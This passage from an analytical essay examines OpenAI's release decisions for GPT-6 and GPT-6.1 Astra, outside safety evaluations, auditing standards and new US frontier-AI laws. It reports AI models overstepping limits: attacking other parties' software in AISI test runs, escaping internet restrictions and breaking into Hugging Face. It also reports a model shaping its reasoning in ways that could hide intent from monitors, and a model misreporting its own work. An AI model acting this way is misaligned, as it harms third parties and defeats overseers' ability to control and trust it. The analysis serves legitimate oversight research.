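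OpenAI ran those tests itself. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the newspaper didn't name the evaluations. The press reports don't mention any outside tester.

Outsiders could therefore check very little, because they didn't know the scores, the pass mark or how many evaluations OpenAI had run. If a company runs 20 tests on two equally safe models, and each test is equally likely to favour either model, the newer one will do worse on about ten. Doing worse on two could be a serious failure or an excellent result, depending on the margin and the number of tests.

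OpenAI's standard for release may depend on the previous model. If OpenAI won't release a model that is clearly less honest than the one before it, GPT-6.1 could have been safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and still have failed. OpenAI could make the decision much easier to check by publishing GPT-6.1's results on the tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, even if it never releases the model.

Jain also described a trade-off. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 was less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. A more persistent model may also continue when it should stop to ask permission. But customers wouldn't want a model that misreports its own work either, so OpenAI might have held GPT-6.1 back for purely commercial reasons.

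### Three explanations for each decision

The public record leaves at least three explanations open for both models.

| Explanation | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outside finding changed the decision | AISI's early results led OpenAI to add safeguards or wait longer | AISI's result on GPT-6 made OpenAI stricter about scope in the next model | A launch plan from before the result arrived, and a later one that changed because of it |
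| OpenAI would have acted anyway | Its framework already required stronger safeguards at the Critical level | The model failed a bar that OpenAI had already set | The same plan or pass mark in a file that predates the outside result |
| Commercial or political pressure decided it | The Hugging Face break-in made a quick release look reckless, while customers were waiting for the model | OpenAI wanted to avoid another scandal, or thought customers would dislike the model | Messages about customers, publicity or government officials from the days before the decision |

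OpenAI's own tests probably prompted the delay of GPT-6 Astra, since the company announced its concerns on the same day it promised outside testing. Outsiders may have influenced how long the delay lasted or which safeguards OpenAI added, but the published dates don't show when AISI's result reached the company. It could have affected both if it arrived on 20 August, but by 2 September, the other possible date, OpenAI had already announced its main safeguards.

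For GPT-6.1, an outside finding could have mattered only indirectly. OpenAI had known for at least 25 days that AISI had caught the previous model going far beyond its assigned task, and Jain named scope as one of the two problems with GPT-6.1. AISI's finding may have led the company to look harder for that problem. It may therefore have helped to stop GPT-6.1's release, even though it didn't stop the previous model's, but there is no public evidence that it did.

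Some other causes were unrelated to any test of GPT-6.1. After a different model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with outside tools. If the pause covered GPT-6.1, the company might not have been able to finish testing it in time for October. OpenAI had also been under scrutiny for months, and its annual developer conference was the next day.

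Political pressure is particularly hard to see. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) says the US government has an undisclosed framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government sent 132 pages, but Marcus says these revealed the framework only "very partly". If an official had asked OpenAI to delay a model, an outsider comparing test results with release dates could easily have credited the delay to the tests.

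Statistics can't establish whether a finding caused a particular delay. Suppose developers delay 20% of launches when evaluators find nothing serious and 30% when they do. Out of every 100 launches with a serious finding, 30 are delayed, but about 20 of those would have been delayed anyway. The chance that the finding caused any particular delay is therefore only one in three. That estimate assumes the two groups of launches are otherwise alike, which they probably aren't. Evaluators find more serious problems in riskier models, and the developers of those models also have more reasons of their own to wait.

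A dated record of what OpenAI intended to do would be much better evidence. If the launch plan from the day before AISI's result arrived already contained the 3 September date, the extra monitoring and the restricted cyber features, the result didn't change them. If the plan changed the day after, the result would be a plausible cause, but an auditor would still have to find out what else happened that day.

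### When a finding changes nothing

When a company receives a bad result and sticks to its plan, it may have ignored the result, or the result may have confirmed a problem the company already knew about and had dealt with. Astra's release includes a plausible example of each.

AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This control might help Astra hide bad intentions from a monitor. OpenAI's own tests showed the same trend, and the company listed it among the seven main points of its safety summary. OpenAI was also releasing Astra with a monitor that checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. If AISI's result didn't change the release decision, the most likely reason is that OpenAI had already reached the same conclusion.

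The supply-chain attacks are harder to explain that way. OpenAI's closest test had found none, so AISI's finding of 60 in 499 runs should have surprised the company. OpenAI may have ignored the result, or it may have decided that its monitoring would stop such an attack in real use. Its forecast from before AISI's test would help to show which explanation is right. If staff already expected Astra to overreach in roughly one run in ten without safeguards, AISI's result confirmed their view. If they expected almost no overreach, someone should have recorded why the result didn't matter.

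### Do evaluations only make developers look responsible?

Some critics think outside evaluations can do harm even when they are accurate. No law requires a developer to give evaluators access, so it can choose who tests a model and for how long. It can then release the model whatever they find and tell customers and politicians that independent experts examined it. People may come to expect evaluators to prove a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. Politicians may also see less need for regulation.

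Developers value external evaluations partly for their credibility. The Frontier Model Forum lists building confidence in safety claims among the benefits, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the results as "additional evidence for claims" about capabilities and safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that companies increasingly rely on such evaluations before deployment, even though evaluators often have limited access, information and time. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises a similar concern about newer arrangements, asking whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

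Evidence can fairly be used to support a claim if it could also have counted against it. The statement "Outside experts tested this model" is true whether the tests went well or badly, so on its own it gives readers no reason to think better of the model.

Evaluators reply that their job is to find things out and that others must decide how to respond. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are, which it could do even if no company ever changed a release date. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that evaluators now have fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.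 People would want to know that whatever companies did next.

AISI's results on Astra support this reply because they made one of OpenAI's main safety claims look weaker. A company that wanted only an endorsement would be unlikely to have chosen them. The reply is less convincing when an evaluator's work appears only in the developer's own report, where the developer decides how prominent to make it.

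The critics are still right that information alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for following up on evaluations, modelled on the oversight of industries such as drugs, transport and finance. A company would have to respond to a finding and fix the problem, and someone would check the fix. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to say what, if anything, it did about the 60 runs in which Astra attacked someone else's software.

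## What can an audit of a release decision certify?

An auditor with good access can usually certify that a developer told the truth about a release and followed its own rules. The auditor can sometimes certify that the developer decided carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion, but almost never that it made the best decision available. The audit rules that governments and companies adopted in 2026 mostly cover truthfulness, compliance and controls, but a reader could easily take a clean report to mean more.

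### Five opinions on one release

The hypothetical company's model scored 52 on a virology test, below the threshold of 60 in the company's safety framework. The company released the model without a filter that would have taken six weeks to add. Its committee estimated that waiting for the filter would cut the chance of a serious attack from 2% to 1%. An auditor could give any of five opinions on this decision, each more ambitious than the one above it.

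| Opinion | Evidence the auditor needs | Where the opinion stops being defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's statements were accurate | Raw results, a repeat of the test, a full list of the tests it ran, records of the outside testers' work | Statements too vague to be false; omissions that matter only on some views |
| The company followed its framework | The version in force that day, dated approvals, proof that staff ran every required test properly | Promises to do what is "appropriate"; situations the framework doesn't cover |
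| Its process was sound | The papers the committee received, separate interviews, notes from someone who attended the meeting | Whether the committee gave the objections real weight |
| Its conclusion was reasonable | An independent estimate of the risk, and a range of defensible views on how bad an attack and a delay would be | Cases where those views lead to different decisions |
| It made the best decision available | Every feasible option, including any that nobody considered, with its likely results and one agreed way of weighing them | In almost every real case |

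The auditor needs some judgement even to give the opinion about accuracy. Suppose the company ran four virology tests and published only the one on which its model scored 52, leaving out another on which the model beat most human experts. Every published sentence is true, but the auditor has to decide whether readers needed to know about the other test.

An auditor assessing the process would check whether the committee knew about the six-week filter, who had estimated its benefits, and whether those people stood to gain from an early launch. She can certify that the committee received the estimate and discussed it for forty minutes. If she had also watched the committee work through the invented case files suggested earlier, she would know whether it ever changes its mind.

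The opinion that a conclusion was reasonable can be weak or strong, depending on the numbers. Waiting was the better choice if an attack would be more than a hundred times as bad as the delay. If careful people put that ratio anywhere from 20 to 500, the auditor would have to call the release reasonable, but she would have said the same if the company had waited. Now suppose the filter would have cut the risk from 12% to 2%. Waiting is then better whenever the ratio is above 10, so all of them would wait, and she can call the release unreasonable.

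An auditor could disprove the claim that a release decision was the best available by finding one option that was safer, cheaper and just as quick. To prove the claim, the auditor would have to rule out every such option, including those no developer had thought of. The auditor could still support a narrower claim, that the company chose the best of the documented options according to its own estimates.

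These opinions can also differ. If the model had scored 61 because of a mistake in the answer key, and the committee had noticed the mistake and released the model anyway, the company would have broken its framework but might have decided well. An auditor should therefore give each opinion separately, not combine them into an overall pass, at every AI Assurance Level.

### Reviews of compliance with a framework

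The audit opinion that researchers have worked out in the most practical detail is the one on whether a company followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company does what its framework promises, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The paper's proposals cover only compliance reviews.

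Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to improve companies' behaviour as well as measure it. Research in other fields suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition for each of the six choices a company has to make when commissioning a review.

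| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also records of procedures, and interviews with staff | Also records of daily work, and technical evidence from models and systems |
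| Measure of compliance | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | Only that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A summary, with fuller results for selected outsiders |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any model | Some delays until the company complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in more key areas |
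| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four firms appear at every level because they know how to audit and keep secrets, though they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know more about frontier AI but are weaker at auditing and keeping secrets.

The minimalist review would certify very little. A company could choose a quiet month, show the reviewer its organisation chart, announce that a review had taken place and change nothing. Homewood and colleagues present the minimalist review as achievable for a leading developer on a first attempt, and they think the more ambitious version is feasible too.

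Yearly reviews are also poorly timed for release decisions. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the review comes six months after the average release. As an alternative, Homewood and colleagues discuss reviews triggered by a planned release. Employees tend to behave better when they know a reviewer is coming, which would be useful in the weeks before a launch. But companies would probably resist such a review because it could delay the launch.

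The controls in the table are specific actions that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. Suppose a framework promises that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) will remain accurate after release. The company could turn this promise into five controls, including naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then checks a random sample of such controls. Checking controls is far easier than deciding whether a safety case is accurate, but a company could carry out all five and still have an inaccurate safety case.

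### Precise rules and the freedom to decide

A company that writes precise rules is easier to audit. Homewood and colleagues criticise commitments so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them, and suggest replacing a sentence such as "we may consult outside experts" with a rule stating when the company must consult them. They also warn that rigid controls could make it harder to respond to a new risk.

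A precise rule can give the wrong result for a particular model. The hypothetical company chose its threshold of 60 before it knew what its next model would be like. A model that scores 52 but can order laboratory supplies might be more dangerous than one that scores 65 but can't.

Companies can also get around a precise rule without breaking it. Suppose scores on the virology test follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a new model averages 62. Any one run has about a 25% chance of falling below 60. If the company runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 60 rises to about 77% (1 − 0.7475⁵). An auditor couldn't call this a breach unless the rule specified which run counts.

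Giving the committee more discretion avoids some of these mistakes but requires trust in the committee. Suppose ten of the next hundred models are dangerous enough to hold back. A fixed threshold would catch seven of them. A conscientious committee that was free to use its judgement would catch nine, and a committee that cared mainly about launch dates would catch five. If *p* is the chance that the committee is conscientious, discretion catches more dangerous models on average when

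9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 7,

which means that *p* must be above 50%. The auditor would like to know which kind of committee she is dealing with, but discretion also makes that harder to find out, because she has no rule against which to check its decisions.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules take more work to write in advance, while open standards take more work to apply each time, so rules make most sense for situations that arise often. A developer may decide thousands of times a year whether an AI agent can use a particular system, but it makes only a few major release decisions. It would therefore do well to write precise rules for agents' permissions and leave more room for judgement about releases.

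One compromise is to set a precise rule for releases but let the company depart from it if it explains why, as Britain's corporate governance code does for listed companies. An auditor could check that the company wrote its explanation before the release and that the explanation matched the evidence, although companies may learn to write explanations that would fit any evidence. Anthropic gave itself more discretion than this compromise would when it replaced its general promise to pause with published arguments about risk, because an explained exception still leaves the rule in place.

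### How accountants and judges handle the same limit

Under International Standard on Auditing 200, which sets out the overall objectives of an audit, a financial auditor's opinion concerns whether a company's accounts follow the applicable reporting rules. It doesn't give assurance about the company's future or "the efficiency or effectiveness with which management has conducted the affairs of the entity". A company that pays far too much for a rival can receive a clean opinion that year, provided its accounts show what it paid and what the rival turned out to be worth.

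Auditors do go further with some estimates. When a bank predicts how much it will lose on bad loans, the auditor may work out her own range and check whether the bank's figure falls inside it. An AI auditor could do the same with the committee's 2% estimate. If her range was 1% to 4%, she could call it reasonable without saying whether the company should have accepted the risk. Her range would be much less reliable than the bank auditor's, because the bank auditor has thousands of past loans to work from and an accounting standard that defines what the estimate should represent.

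American courts take a similar approach to company directors under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, courts rarely ask whether the decision was good.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware Supreme Court decision, shows how much weight courts can put on procedure when they review directors' decisions. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The stock had recently traded at about $38, but the court still found the directors grossly negligent because they hadn't properly informed themselves. If they had spent a week studying the deal and then accepted the same price, they would probably have won.

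An AI auditor could copy this approach by examining how a release committee decided and criticising the decision itself only if it was irrational. That would help her avoid relying too much on hindsight, and it would protect companies from punishment for reasonable risks that turned out badly. But committees can learn to produce the paperwork an auditor looks for. After *Van Gorkom*, boards increasingly paid investment banks for opinions that a deal's price was fair, and critics complained that these opinions served mainly to protect the directors.

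The comparison with shareholders also fails for people outside the company. Shareholders chose to invest, can spread their money across many companies and profit when a gamble succeeds, whereas someone killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have heard of the developer.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $3 billion from a release, and the release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage to others. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion. Careful, loyal directors could approve the release for their shareholders' benefit, and an auditor who applied the business judgment rule would find nothing wrong.

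The law treats injured outsiders differently. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. Weighing the six-week delay against the attack it might prevent is essentially the same comparison. So when strangers bear the risk, courts are sometimes willing to judge whether a decision was reasonable, and not only how someone made it. They usually do so after an accident, when they know what the harm was and can order people to give evidence. An AI auditor often has to judge a release without knowing what harm it will cause and without the power to compel evidence.

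### What current rules ask auditors to conclude

Illinois became the first US state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law shares a core template with California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But neither of those laws requires an annual outside audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

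| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an outside auditor or evaluator must conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; yearly audits begin in 2028 | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and how good its internal controls are |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026; audits remain optional | Whether the company followed its internal safety standards, with any deficiencies and the limits of the audit |
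| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing, because it requires no yearly audit |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Results of tests on some models, with no verdict on the release |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |

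The Illinois audit covers more than paperwork, because a developer must publish a framework that sets out its danger thresholds and safeguards, and must then comply with it. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates enactment, also required the framework to explain how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work and barred developers from tying payment to the audit's result.

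An Illinois auditor can report on whether a company followed its framework and, to some extent, whether its process was sound. The auditor doesn't have to say whether the thresholds are set at the right level, because the company chooses them.

The phrase "substantially complied" leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. A company could keep 39 of its 40 commitments, or 97.5%, and miss the one that required a filter on its most dangerous model. A sensible auditor would give the missing filter far more weight, but the phrase doesn't specify how much. Readers will depend on her explanation of the deviation, which the company must publish but can redact.

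The financial penalties are modest. According to Levi and colleagues, a large developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so even the larger penalty is under 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

Two California laws regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone conducting a covered AI audit must register with the state from 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors with proven expertise can also apply for a voluntary credential as Independent Verification Organizations.

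An audit may still influence how a court judges a company's decisions. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An article on Mondaq describes the meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A jury deciding whether a release was reasonable might then hear that the company passed an audit that didn't cover that question. AB 1405 requires each report to describe the audit's limitations, so an auditor could state there that she hadn't assessed whether the company should have released the model.

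Governor Newsom may want auditors to do more. On 18 September he ordered state officials to consult experts and recommend, by 16 November, whether auditors should work inside frontier developers and verify the developers' risk assessments.

A company that signs the EU's code agrees to submit a report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. In the report, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to go ahead. Outside evaluators must test some models, but the company argues for the release and officials assess the argument. This is a sensible division of labour, since officials, unlike private auditors, have a public mandate to decide which risks are acceptable.

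The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all attempted break-ins and it does, the monitor is operating as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't specify a single way to test these safeguards, so two companies could receive the same favourable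 opinion after very different audits.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit may examine a safety decision more closely than any of these audits. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance.

Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is a claim about what the company knew when it decided to run the tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs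 its social value. To accept that argument, a court would have to weigh harms against benefits, which none of the audits above requires.

OpenAI says it has published detailed reports on the Hugging Face hack and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson also told reporters that California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Even if that is true, it would show only that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals.

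Bonta says OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath. An Apollo researcher who hears that a director refused to delay a release for fear of losing a customer may be unable to publish it, but a court could order the director to answer questions about it.

Courts also have limits. Conversations with lawyers are usually privileged, judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and the parties may settle before the public sees any evidence. A trial could also take years. When IBTimes UK reported on the suit in November, no court had ruled on either claim. The 80 or so losses of control cited in the complaint come from OpenAI's own reports to the state and are not separately confirmed attacks.

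The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation proved against each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, that would come to only $200,000 per defendant, though it could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents, or to give up profits, could matter much more.

### What would let an audit certify more?

A developer could make its decisions easier to judge by giving the auditor a dated decision record, like the one described earlier, before each major release. The record should also include the company's estimates for each option and its reasons for rejecting the ones it didn't choose. The auditor would keep a copy so that nobody could improve the reasoning afterwards. In the invented case, the auditor could check whether the committee's 2% had been 4% until the week of the launch.

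The main objection to decision records is that they can be used in lawsuits. A record showing that the committee knew about a danger and went ahead could help prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues raise the same problem with compliance reviews, and California's suit gives companies a new reason to worry. Staff may respond by writing less, or by writing with a future judge in mind. American hospitals faced a similar problem, and a 2005 federal law keeps certain patient safety reports out of most court cases. Similar protection might lead AI developers to keep more honest records, but it would also withhold evidence from people harmed by a bad decision.

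Developers could also register forecasts before a release. A developer might predict how often users would get past its safeguards in the first three months, or how often its agents would exceed their permissions. It would also specify which test run counts, so it couldn't run the test five times and choose the lowest score.

Suppose the company makes 50 such forecasts in a year and gives each bad outcome a 10% chance. About five should happen. If 15 do, the company was almost certainly too optimistic, because the chance of at least 15 would be less than 1 in 10,000 if its forecasts were right and the outcomes independent. An auditor could then reasonably distrust its next estimate of a more serious risk.

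Registered forecasts, like counts of lesser incidents, may reveal little about rare catastrophes. A company might also choose forecast questions that make it look good, so the auditor should write some of them.

A record of dissent could help an auditor judge whether a release committee gave objections real weight. Before the meeting, each member would write down their view and reasons without seeing anyone else's. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why this could matter. Engineers at a contractor had advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' original written recommendation.

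People may be less candid if they know an auditor will read their objections. Some will keep quiet, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers, while others may object to every release to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. The auditor would learn most from an objection by someone who usually supports releases. Removing names would help in a large group, but in a committee of five, everyone could probably guess who wrote what.

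Insurers could estimate the risk independently, and they would lose money if they were wrong. If an insurer charges $20 million to cover a $1 billion loss, it presumably thinks the chance of paying out is below 2%. If it would charge $10 million once the company had added the filter, the difference would show the committee how much the insurer thinks the filter reduces the risk. The auditor could compare both prices with the committee's own figures.

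Insurers cover only part of the harm. If an attack would cause $100 billion in damage, cutting its chance by one percentage point is worth $1 billion, but the premium on a policy limited to $1 billion would fall by only about $10 million. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on. The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for each reactor. In 1957, Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined total, so insurers had no reason to estimate the cost of accidents that exceeded it.
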